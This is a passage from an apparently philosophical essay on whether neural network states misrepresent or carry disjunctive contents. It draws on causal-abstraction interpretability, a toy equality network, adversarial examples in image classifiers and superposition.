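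Yetman also objects to tying representation to a task. A map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, or between any other two points in the city. If BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb only relative to one grammar test, that tells us little about how it will translate the sentence or answer a question about it. This suggests improving Harding's test by making the same correction in several tasks that depend on part of speech. If the correction helped in all of them, the researcher's choice of measure would matter less. That result still wouldn't exclude "verb or verb-like noun", because the later layers might make the same mistake about verb-like nouns in every task.

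Chalmers keeps the possibility of error only as a test for theories of content. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, he says that on most theories, content depends on the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both. He adds that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate, which is also the difficulty with "waltzes". The possibility of error can't remove that indeterminacy, because "verb" and "verb or verb-like noun" both allow for error. If a misspelled adjective set off the same activation, the activation would be false on either reading.

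## A network that is wrong about one kind of pair: choosing between two algorithms

The problem with "waltzes" might arise only because nobody knows everything BERT's activations do. To rule that out, we can use a network small enough that a researcher could list every input and try every intervention. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) raises the disjunction problem for a network that solves a task psychologists use to test abstract thought.

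The subject sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the shapes are related in the same way as the faces. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds with two smiles, because both pairs match, and for a diamond and a circle with a smile and a frown, because both pairs differ. The answer is "no" for two diamonds with a smile and a frown. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do this if somebody first gives them symbols to help, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

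### Matching an algorithm to a network

The obvious algorithm for the task, M, checks whether the shapes are the same and whether the expressions are the same, then answers "yes" if the two results agree. It has two internal variables, "same shape" and "same expression", each of which is 1 or 0.

Geiger and colleagues work through a small network that carries out M, and the one here is a simplified version. Let *x*₃ and *x*₄ stand for the two faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. Two units compare them:

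*u* = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄) and *v* = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃).

Unit *u* fires only for a smile followed by a frown, and *v* fires only for a frown followed by a smile, so neither fires if the faces match. Two other units compare the shapes in the same way. The later layers output "yes" if none of the four units fires or if one unit in each pair fires.

It isn't enough that M and the network give the same answers, since a memorised list of 16 answers would do that too. Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues use, also requires interventions to match. Suppose the network sees two diamonds with a frown and a smile, and answers "no". A researcher runs it again on two smiles, records that *u* and *v* are silent, and writes those values into the first run. The network now answers "yes". In M, the matching change sets "same expression" from 0 to 1, which also turns "no" into "yes".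 The general condition is

τ(network after intervention *i*) = M after intervention ω(*i*),

where τ translates the network's activations into values of M's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on M. If the condition holds for every intervention that ω covers, M is an abstraction of the network.

Trained networks usually spread a variable over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that searches for such variables by gradient descent, and found a perfect match for simple equality relations. According to Geiger and colleagues, a network trained on the task with two pairs implements M when researchers measure a layer's activations along rotated axes.

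Geiger and colleagues suggest that a part of a network gets its content from the variable it matches, provided that we already know what the inputs and outputs mean. On this view, *u* and *v* both being inactive would mean "same expression".

### Removing one unit

If we delete *u*, a smile followed by a frown no longer makes any face unit fire, so the later layers treat the two faces as the same.

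| Faces | Unit *v* | "Same expression" | "Same expression, or a smile then a frown" | Right answers, out of 4 shape pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smile, smile | silent | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| frown, frown | silent | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| frown, smile | fires | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| smile, frown | silent | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The damaged network gets 4 of the 16 possible inputs wrong and agrees with M on the other 12. On the error reading, we still take M to be the network's algorithm, so an inactive *v* means "same expression" and misrepresents a smile followed by a frown. But we could instead use an algorithm M*, which is like M except that its second variable is "same expression, or a smile then a frown". M* gives the network's answer on all 16 inputs, and on this disjunctive reading *v* is never wrong.

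M* also does better than M under interventions. There are 256 ways to choose one input to run and another from which to copy the face unit's output. M correctly predicts the result for 192 of them and fails for the 64 in which the copied output comes from a smile followed by a frown, while M* is correct for all 256. An algorithm's interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of results it predicts correctly, which is 75% for M and 100% for M*.

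M and M* also predict the same result if a researcher sets the state directly instead of copying it from another input, since both compare the second variable with "same shape" in the final step. They differ only about which faces should put the network into that state. For any network, a researcher can define a variable that has the value 1 in exactly the cases that put a state into its "same" value. An algorithm with that variable will fit at least as well as M, and better whenever the network makes a mistake of this kind. Fit alone is therefore never a reason to prefer the error reading to the disjunctive one.

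Requiring that a representation be capable of error doesn't help here, just as it didn't with "waltzes". If somebody set the second variable to 0 when both faces were smiling, as Geiger and colleagues imagine, the variable would be false in both M and M*. M* removes only the errors that occur when the network runs undisturbed, which are the errors we wanted to explain.

One could try to penalise M* for fitting too well. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that an algorithm with no internal variables fits any network perfectly and explains nothing. They therefore score a hypothesis on both its fit and its strength, which is the proportion of inputs it explains using some internal variable. They also let different algorithms explain different inputs. In a small GPT-2 model trained to evaluate logical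 expressions, one such combination fitted 88% of the 64 inputs perfectly, while each of its algorithms fitted fewer than half.

This gives us a third option for the damaged network: applying M only to the 12 inputs the network gets right and leaving the other 4 unexplained. This option fits perfectly with a strength of 75%, and it leaves open whether the network is wrong about the faces or right about something broader. But M* also has an internal variable, so it fits perfectly with a strength of 100%. The score rules out empty hypotheses, but it ranks M*, the disjunctive hypothesis, first.

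### Is "same expression" simpler?

Geiger and colleagues suggest three reasons why M might still be the better explanation. One is that M is simpler, which may justify a worse fit, as when a scientist accepts a straight line that misses some of the points.

In the toy network, M isn't clearly simpler than M*. M uses one rule, "are these the same?", three times, whereas M* needs a second rule. But we can describe M*'s second variable without an "or", as "the second face smiles only if the first one does". A single unit of the kind used here can compute that, and the damaged network has just one. The intact network needs two units to compute "same expression". M* is therefore simpler if we measure simplicity by the parts the network needs.

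This changes with more expressions. Ten expressions give 100 ordered pairs of faces. "Same expression" is as short as before, but M* has to single out one of the 90 unequal pairs, and no neat rule covers that pair any longer. M is then simpler in nearly any vocabulary. So simplicity supports the error reading best when errors are rare and have no pattern.

This preference for simplicity is partly independent of the analyst's interests. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn compact solutions, which would make simplicity a fact about learning and not just a matter of taste. But then it seems that simplicity should be measured in terms of the network's own parts, and for two expressions, M* is simpler in those terms.

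### Predicting new cases

Another reason is that simpler algorithms may predict better. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down. If the child is using M, they should be able to solve the task with shapes and arrows.

In the toy network, by contrast, this test favors M*. Suppose we feed the network arrows through the inputs that used to carry faces, with 1 for up and 0 for down. M implies that it will get all 16 combinations right. M* implies that it will fail on an up arrow followed by a down arrow. It does fail there, because the exception is part of its mechanism and so carries over to the new task.

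M predicts no better than M* if the exception in M* is narrow enough. Imagine a network that takes pairs of face photographs and misjudges one pair because of an odd shadow. If M* makes an exception for that pair only, it makes the same predictions as M for every other pair. M* predicts worse only if its exception is too broad, for example if it covers all photographs with shadows, and a cautious analyst could always avoid this by keeping the exception narrow.

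Geiger and colleagues also treat failure on new cases oddly. If the child failed with arrows, they would conclude that the child's internal state represents at best sameness within a limited domain, which revises the state's content instead of finding an error. By contrast, they would rather call the failure on one pair of faces a misrepresentation. Both verdicts are natural, but predictive success doesn't explain the difference, because in each case the description that includes the exception predicts what happens.

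M has an advantage if the network is going to change. Further training may remove the exception, and M will then describe the network better than M*. Geiger and colleagues count such changes among the things we usually want to predict. They concede that for a single network at a single time, with a fixed list of inputs and outputs, it is hard to see what more anyone could ask for than the kind of causal match M* provides.

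Whether a prediction comes true doesn't depend on who made it, but someone has to decide which predictions matter, and that depends on what they plan to do with the network. An engineer who will never retrain the damaged network should use M*, while one who is about to retrain it has a reason to use M.

### A larger system that corrects the answer

The remaining reason seems the best of the three. If a larger system corrects the network's answer as a mistake, the network may be moving towards M, much as in Buckner's forward-looking theory. Suppose the network sorts cards for a machine that checks each result and adjusts the weights after a failure. Whether those adjustments move the network towards "same expression" is a fact about the machine and doesn't depend on an analyst examining it.

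Even if the machine checks against the right answers, the error may not get corrected. When the damaged network sees a smile followed by a frown, *v* is silent, and gradient descent doesn't change the weights into or out of a silent unit of this kind. The error might still be corrected if the shape units change or the engineers add a new unit.

This reason also makes content depend on the network's surroundings, as it did for the bird and scenery teams. A second machine, built to use M*'s answers, would never correct the damaged network. The verdict therefore depends on what the builders of the two machines wanted, though not on the analyst's interests. The reason also doesn't apply to a network stored on a disk with nothing to correct it.

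### Do internal variables predict mistakes?

Geiger and colleagues support the link between algorithms and prediction with an experiment on language models. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answer to an unfamiliar question would be right. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. In one, the model had to say whether a price lay between two others. It got 96% right when the prices were in dollars, 91% when they were in lira and 80% when the questions contained typos.

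Their most successful method starts from an algorithm for the task and the part of the model that matches one of the algorithm's variables. It runs the model on a new question and copies that part's activation into runs on several questions the model answers correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm implies, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new question is right.

Huang and colleagues measured how well each method ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the lira questions, their method scored 0.856, while the best score based on the model's confidence in its own output was 0.631. On a task about who gave something to whom, with names from another language, the scores were 0.997 and 0.767. Their method came first in 8 of 10 tests, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods' average. It did less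 well on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, for which the only known algorithm is very incomplete. On ordinary MMLU questions it scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 achieved using the model's confidence.

This is good evidence that the variables are part of how the model handles new inputs. It also shows a practical advantage of algorithms like M. The researchers could find the variable without studying wrong answers, but nobody can write down the exceptions in M* without first knowing where the model fails.

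But the experiment doesn't compare M with M*, and the method would have trouble with the damaged network. Suppose the new input is two diamonds with a smile and a frown. The network answers "yes", but the right answer is "no". To determine what effect the copied activation should have, Huang and colleagues infer the variable's value from either the model's answer or the input. If we use the answer, M implies that "same expression" was 1, because the shapes match and the network answered "yes". We then copy the inactive state of *v* into the 12 inputs that the network gets right. All 12 outputs match what M implies for the value 1, so the method predicts that the network's original answer is correct, although it is wrong.

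If we infer the value from the faces instead, it should be 0. All 12 outputs then differ from what M implies, so the method detects the mistake. But we have now specified that the state should track sameness of expression. If we had specified M*'s variable instead, the method would have detected no mistake.

The method presumably works in Llama because many of Llama's mistakes occur when the model is no longer following the algorithm. The activation may not clearly encode either value of the variable, or the variable may stop controlling the answer. The damaged network, by contrast, follows M's last step perfectly, starting from a value that is either false or true of something broader. Huang and colleagues' results therefore favour M's variable over no variable, but they don't favour M over M*.

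### Any algorithm in any network?

So far the mapping between the network and the algorithm has been simple, since "same expression" matched the silence of one or two units. With a more complicated mapping, a researcher can find variables where there don't seem to be any. Geiger and colleagues describe an algorithm that computes "same shape" and, separately, the task's final answer. It has no variable for "same expression", but a researcher can recover one, because the expressions are the same exactly when "same shape" and the final answer agree. With a suitable translation of interventions, this algorithm implements M.

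Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, any network that solves a task implements every algorithm that solves it. The proof assumes that the number of possible inputs is countable, and that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible output. It also assumes that the network is large enough, and ordered in the right way, for the algorithm to fit.

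The toy network falls outside the theorem because it discards the difference between two smiles and two frowns. Real networks lose much less. When Sutter and colleagues trained complicated mappings on a version of the equality task, they matched over 80% of interventions even in untrained networks with random weights. For the task about who gave something to whom, they got a nearly perfect match in untrained language models. That match broke down on names that weren't in the mapping's training data, which suggests that the match partly reflected memorised examples.

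The theorem implies that a network with the damaged network's mistakes would implement countless algorithms besides M* that give the same answers by different steps. It doesn't imply that the network implements M, because M gives different answers. If a state's content were simply its role in an algorithm that the network implements, the state would have a content from every such algorithm. We therefore can't determine content from causal role without some limit on the mappings.

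Researchers often allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that this limit isn't always enough. Using a rotation followed by a small linear adjustment, they found a "variable" in the language model Pythia-1B through which the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural, although English has no such rule. The mapping had joined a direction that separates men from women to an unrelated direction that changes the verb. They found a similar false match in Llama-3.1-8B for carrying the one in two-digit addition. Removing the two dimensions the mapping used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently didn't need them to add.

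Geiger and colleagues respond to the 2025 theorem by keeping a permissive definition of implementation but requiring a good explanation to help its users predict what they want to predict. That requirement seems reasonable for explanations, but if content depends on which algorithm explains the network best, whether a state is false will depend partly on what people want to predict.

Better limits on mappings would rule out many bad hypotheses, including the one about gender and verbs. They wouldn't help us choose between M and M*, because the second variable in each algorithm maps to the same unit and has the same effects. Any rule that lets a researcher map "same expression" to *v* being inactive also allows "same expression, or a smile then a frown".

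## Altered images that fool classifiers: error or a real pattern people cannot see

The damaged network made mistakes because somebody had deleted one of its units, but intact image classifiers make stranger mistakes. Someone with access to a classifier's weights can alter a photograph that it correctly labels "dog" so that it labels the photograph "cat", even though the changes to the pixels are too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which a classifier labelled an altered picture of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

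On the error reading, the activation for "cat" is false because the altered picture shows a dog. But photographs of cats might share a faint pattern that people can't see, and the alteration might add that pattern to the picture of the dog. The activation could then mean "a cat or the cat pattern", which would make it true. Experimental evidence supports the existence of this pattern, whereas in the earlier cases the disjunctive reading only redescribed the network's behaviour.

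### How an invisible change can have a large effect

A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). Suppose somebody raises half of these numbers by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowers the other half by 0.01. Nobody would notice the difference, but the output of a unit that adds up the raised numbers and subtracts the lowered ones would rise by 3,072 × 0.01, or about 31.

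To find a change that works, an attacker uses the method that trains networks, but adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's error on the label "cat", moves every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces this error, and repeats. The total change to each pixel must stay within a limit, often 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

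Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such changes work because they alter patterns that really do help to classify ordinary photographs. They define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to a picture *x*, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let *y* be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

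E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still goes with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. For example, suppose ear shape has the value 1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of pictures. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an invisible change can shift it by at most 0.1, its usefulness under attack is still 0.7. A faint pattern that matches the label in 85% of pictures has a usefulness of 0.7, but if an invisible change can shift it by 2, its usefulness under attack is −1.3, so it now indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features, because the training error doesn't depend on how easily an attacker could change them.

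### Learning about cats from pictures of other things

To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network in the usual way and then altered its training pictures. They chose a new class for each picture, changed the picture slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. In one version they chose the new class at random, and in the other they gave all pictures of the same original class the same wrong label, so every picture of a bird might be labelled "cat". To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with the labels mixed up.

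They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary, with the right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered and relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered and relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gives the more striking result, because a network that learned what birds look like from those pictures would label birds as cats in the test. To recognise real cats, it had to learn from what the alterations added.

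In the random version, altering a picture towards "cat" might also make it look very faintly like a cat, which may explain some of the accuracy. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. This is less of a problem for the fixed version, in which the visible shapes consistently point to the wrong class.

The theory also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If both networks have learned the same faint patterns from similar photographs, a change to those patterns will affect both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the pictures with fixed wrong labels. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from those pictures.

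### Evidence about the pattern, not about the content

The experiment shows that some of the patterns predict labels on new photographs, and that networks can learn them. It doesn't show that the "cat" activation means the pattern. Someone who holds the error reading can say that the network uses the pattern as evidence of cats, much as a doctor uses spots as evidence of measles. If Colleen paints spots on her face, the doctor may diagnose measles because spots really do go with measles. The doctor is right about the spots, but the diagnosis is still false.

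The "cat" output is more plausibly supposed to indicate the pattern in the new networks than in the original one. Under the fixed rule, none of the pictures labelled "cat" showed a cat, so if training fixes a state's function, the new networks' "cat" output presumably has the function of indicating the pattern. The original network learned the label from photographs of cats, so if both networks responded to the same pattern in an altered picture of a dog, only the original would be making an error.

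We also readily call people wrong in similar cases. Buckner reports an experiment in which altered pictures apparently fooled people who had little time to look, so that they often took a cat for a dog. No one would conclude that these people used "dog" to mean "dog or altered cat". We know from the rest of their lives what they mean by "dog", and that knowledge makes their answer an error, even if a real pattern in the pictures misled them.

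### Alterations that teach a network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an alteration can fool a network without adding any useful pattern. The method uses ten other networks that had learned the same task from different random starting weights. At each step, it changes the picture so as to move the target network towards the wrong class while keeping the other ten on the right one. In symbols, it reduces

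L(*f*, *x*, wrong class) + average over *i* of L(*fᵢ*, *x*, right class),

where L is the error, *f* is the target network and the *fᵢ* are the other ten. A pattern that all the networks had learned would move the other ten towards the wrong class too, so the method avoids it.

Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
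| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after training on the altered pictures, with right labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same, with labels shifted by the fixed rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's pictures learned to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels, which is why it did worse than chance when tested against the correct labels. Even with the ordinary attack, the visible shapes mattered more than the hidden pattern (40.4% against 23.7%). The hidden pattern mattered more when Nakkiran limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel (33.2% against 27.3%), so its contribution depends partly on the attack.

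Nakkiran also made a task with no hidden pattern to find. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels seems to have made it fragile.

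Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that useful features explain all adversarial examples. Nakkiran's pictures don't fool other networks, and they pointed out that other networks also learn nothing from them, as their theory predicts. That is a good defence of the theory, but the disjunctive reading doesn't cover these pictures. If the activation means "a cat or the cat pattern", it is false of a dog that Nakkiran's method has altered, because the picture contains neither. To make the activation true again, we would have to widen its content to whatever makes it fire.

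### Patterns that help only one kind of learning

Ilyas and colleagues measured the patterns' usefulness only for networks that learn from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether the patterns also help networks that learn from pictures without labels. They tested three such methods, which train a network to match different versions of the same picture, fill in missing patches, or remove added noise. With each method, they trained networks on pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and then trained a probe to read the class from the activations.

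Li and colleagues divided each method's accuracy with robust or non-robust features by its accuracy with ordinary pictures, then took the lowest ratio across the four methods, which included learning from labels. Robust features scored 0.791 on CIFAR-10 and 0.672 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, while non-robust features scored 0.307 and 0.134. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different types of network trained on labels, but poorly between networks that had learned by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning rather than truly useful features.

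These results are good evidence that the patterns are less useful than visible shapes, but not that the patterns are absent. If most of the cat photographs in a collection came from an agency that puts a faint watermark on its pictures, a network trained to predict labels would probably use the watermark. A network trained to fill in missing patches might ignore it, because reproducing it would hardly improve the result. The watermark would still be in the photographs, though it wouldn't be a property of the cats.

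### Both kinds exist

More recent work makes it hard to argue that all adversarial examples are of one kind. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both main experiments on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples reached 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed wrong labels. Networks trained on examples made with Nakkiran's method reached 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would achieve.

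Crawford and colleagues then estimated how common each kind is. For each altered picture that fooled a network, they showed the original and altered versions to four other networks trained in the same way from different starting weights. If the alteration moved these networks' answers less than a tenth as far as a real change of class would, it counted as a "bug" of the network under attack. When the attack could change each colour value by at most 1 step out of 255, 64.3% of the successful alterations were bugs. The share fell to 39.6% at 3 steps, 14.5% at 5 and 0.2% at 8. So as attacks get stronger, they go from mostly exploiting one network's peculiarities to mostly exploiting patterns that several networks share.

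Bugs are also easier to undo. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label the attacker had chosen, while 85.7% of those made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct one. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds differ by degree. The term *bug* may also cover several causes, including interference between properties that share a layer's dimensions, the cause named in the title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

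In medicine, a pattern that people can't see might be a sign of disease or only an effect of the imaging process. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the experiment with random wrong labels on five collections of medical images. Networks trained only on the alterations reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%.

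Mouton and colleagues also used adversarial training, which discourages a network from relying on such patterns by adding altered pictures to its training. This lowered accuracy on ordinary tissue slides from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% on slides with added blur, noise and similar damage. The patterns therefore help on images that resemble the training images, but seem to do harm when the image quality changes. We would expect this if the patterns came from the imaging process, but blur might also hide a faint sign of real disease.

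### Misleading patterns in ordinary photographs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Jammers* that non-robust features also mislead networks on photographs that nobody has altered. If so, the dispute is harder to dismiss, because these errors don't require an attack. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. In their main comparisons, the ordinary network was wrong and the adversarially trained one was right on 4.3% to 5.0% of the photographs.

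Such disagreements don't prove much by themselves, because any two networks will differ on some pictures. In one pair, only the other network was right on 2,140 photographs and only the ordinary network was right on 5,002, so relying on non-robust features presumably helped more often than it hurt. Filtering out the photographs' fine detail gives better evidence. The ordinary network then got 31.8% of the 2,140 right. Some of that gain was inevitable, because it had previously got all of them wrong. But the same filter lowered its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on photographs that both networks had got right, so fine detail probably caused some of the 2,140 errors.

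Zhang and colleagues also moved the fine detail from these photographs to others that both networks had classified correctly. The wrong label carried over only 0.17% of the time. They infer that the detail misleads a network only in combination with the rest of the original picture. That would make it unlike a cat's stripes, which one could add to a picture of a dog. But the visible shapes in the new pictures favoured the right answer, so the misleading detail may have kept its effect and been outweighed by stronger evidence. Moving it to pictures that the network found difficult would be a fairer test.

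### Lens flares and migraines

Buckner argues that some non-robust features may be artefacts, which arise from an interaction between the world and the process that records or analyses it. This is a third possibility, besides random quirks of a network and real patterns in the world.

Lens flare is one of Buckner's examples. We can use the bright rings in a photograph taken towards the sun to infer something about where the light came from and how strong it was, so they are useful for prediction. But the scene contained no rings, and their appearance depends on the lens as much as on the sun. Buckner also describes a favourite cycling route in Germany, where sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him the jagged visual disturbance that precedes a migraine. It happened nowhere else during that stay. The disturbance was therefore a perfect indicator of being in that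 forest on a sunny day, but it wasn't a feature of the forest.

The same could be true of the cat pattern. A camera, a file format or the network's own early layers might turn some property of fur into a faint regularity that correlates with the label "cat". The regularity would predict cats in photographs made and processed the same way, as Ilyas and colleagues found, without being a property of cats.

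However, a pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in feathers that look uniformly dull to us. Those contrasts may explain why one bird attracts another. Buckner suggests that networks that predict how proteins fold might succeed partly by using patterns that people can't grasp. If scientists rejected every such pattern, they might discard discoveries as well as artefacts.

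### Green, grue and cats

Buckner connects this problem to a riddle about induction posed by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. But if "grue" means "green before time *t* or blue after time *t*", where *t* is in the future, then every emerald examined so far is also grue. The riddle is why we should expect the next emerald, examined after *t*, to be green and not blue.

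Whether "grue" or "green" looks like an artificial disjunction depends on which words we start with, just as the simplicity of "same expression" depended on how we described the damaged network. If we start with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before *t* or green after *t*), then "green" means "grue before *t* or bleen after *t*". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because we have long used it in successful predictions. The philosopher W. V. Quine added that evolution shaped which similarities people notice, because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. A network has no such evolutionary history, so we have no reason to expect it to group things by the same similarities.

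Nakkiran's main objection to the definition of a non-robust feature is a version of the same riddle. For any robust feature, such as ear shape, we can define another function that agrees with it on every natural photograph and differs only on altered ones. By the definition above, this function may well count as a useful, non-robust feature, although all its usefulness comes from ear shape. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every collection of pictures has non-robust features of this kind.

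Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such constructions, but point out that these can't explain their experimental results. Suppose the function were ear shape plus a fragile component that is useless for telling cats from dogs. An attacker could change the function's value by changing only the fragile component. A new network trained on the altered pictures would learn to rely on that component and do no better than guessing on ordinary photographs. In the experiment, the new networks did much better than guessing, so at least some of the patterns must be useful by themselves.

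An important difference from "grue" is that networks did classify new photographs by using the patterns, whereas we have no evidence that anybody could predict the colour of future emeralds better by using "grue". This success has limits, as the blurred tissue slides show. It also doesn't settle what the networks represent. Goodman asked which properties we should rely on when predicting new cases, while the disjunction problem is about which property a state already represents. A network might rely on a good predictor of cats in order to represent cats, or it might represent only the predictor.

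### How to tell an artefact from a property

Buckner proposes looking for the same feature with several independent methods. If it turns up every time, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. By this test, the study by Li and colleagues is evidence that many non-robust features are artefacts of learning from labels. The agreement among the networks that Crawford and colleagues trained is weaker evidence that such features are real patterns. Those networks shared a design, a training method and a set of photographs, so their agreement could as easily come from a shared artefact. The test can't be decisive, because a real feature can fail it, as a colour that only birds see would if all the observers were human.

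Another test is to change a possible cause of the pattern and see whether the pattern changes too. Medicine that stopped the visual disturbance in Buckner's example would leave the forest as it was. For the cat pattern, researchers could photograph the same cats with several cameras, save the pictures in several formats, and trim or dye the fur. If the pattern changed with the camera but not with the fur, it would be an artefact of the camera. If it changed with the fur and stayed the same across cameras, it would much more likely be a property of cats. Editing the pixels can't settle this, because it shows only what the network responds to, not what produced the pattern.

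Some cases would remain unclear even with perfect knowledge of the causes. Buckner points out that the director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares on purpose. Those flares are part of what the film is meant to show. A flare in a holiday photograph is useful evidence for someone who wants to know where the sun was, but a defect for someone who wants to know what was on the beach. The flare comes from the lens in either case, but whether we call it an artefact depends partly on what we want to find out.

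### The pattern and the animal

None of these tests settles whether the "cat" activation is supposed to represent the pattern or the animal, which is a separate question from whether the pattern is in the image. Even if the pattern were a real property of cat fur, an altered photograph of a dog would still not show a cat. If the pattern were an artefact of the camera, a unit's function could still be to detect it.

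| Picture | "cat" | "a cat or the cat pattern" | "whatever fires it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary photograph of a cat | true | true | true |
| dog with the cat pattern added | false | true | true |
| dog altered by Nakkiran's method | false | false | true |

Only the last column avoids error altogether, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give an idea of how much it would have to include. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, they repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until a network trained on CIFAR-10 classified it as a cat with more than 90% confidence. They then measured how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. Real photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20 directions, depending on the measure. By one of these measures, the pictures classified as cats varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible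 directions, and many looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues found the same in CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Pictures that matched a sensible description varied in about as many directions as pictures that matched a string of random letters. Content broad enough to make every such response correct would have almost nothing to do with cats.

Buckner says that altered pictures usually have no "ground truth" about what they depict. That seems right for pictures made from noise, because no animal was photographed. It is less convincing for a dog photograph with changes too small to see. A dog stood in front of the camera, and changing each colour value by a few steps doesn't alter that. If the classifier's output is supposed to identify the animal in the photograph, then an output of "cat" is false.

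There is good reason to think the classifier's output is supposed to identify the animal, because the people who built the classifier labelled its training pictures by animal and use its answers that way. A unit in the middle of the network may instead be supposed to indicate a pattern. Suppose one unit fires at the cat pattern, and later layers use its firing as evidence of a cat. When an attacker adds the pattern to a picture of a dog, the unit could correctly indicate the pattern while the output misidentifies the animal, just as the water unit could correctly indicate the lake. But if Nakkiran's method makes the same unit fire without adding the pattern, the unit is wrong too, even if it is only supposed to indicate the pattern.

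## A layer with more properties than dimensions: firings caused by overlap

Some altered pictures fool a classifier without containing any pattern that predicts the wrong label. One possible cause is that a layer of the classifier encodes more properties than it has dimensions, so some properties partly set off the detectors for others.

A layer with 512 units outputs 512 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with 512 dimensions. Many researchers think networks encode properties as directions in such a space. Only 512 directions can be at right angles to each other, and networks often need more. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of ResNet-18, an image classifier that chooses among 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions. Some of its directions have to overlap, which researchers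 call superposition.

Suppose property *i* is present with strength *aᵢ* and has the direction *vᵢ*, an arrow of length 1. The layer's activation is the sum of these arrows, each multiplied by its strength. To find out whether property *j* is present, a later unit measures how far the activation extends along *vⱼ*:

score for *j* = *aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ*(*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*), summed over every other property *i*.

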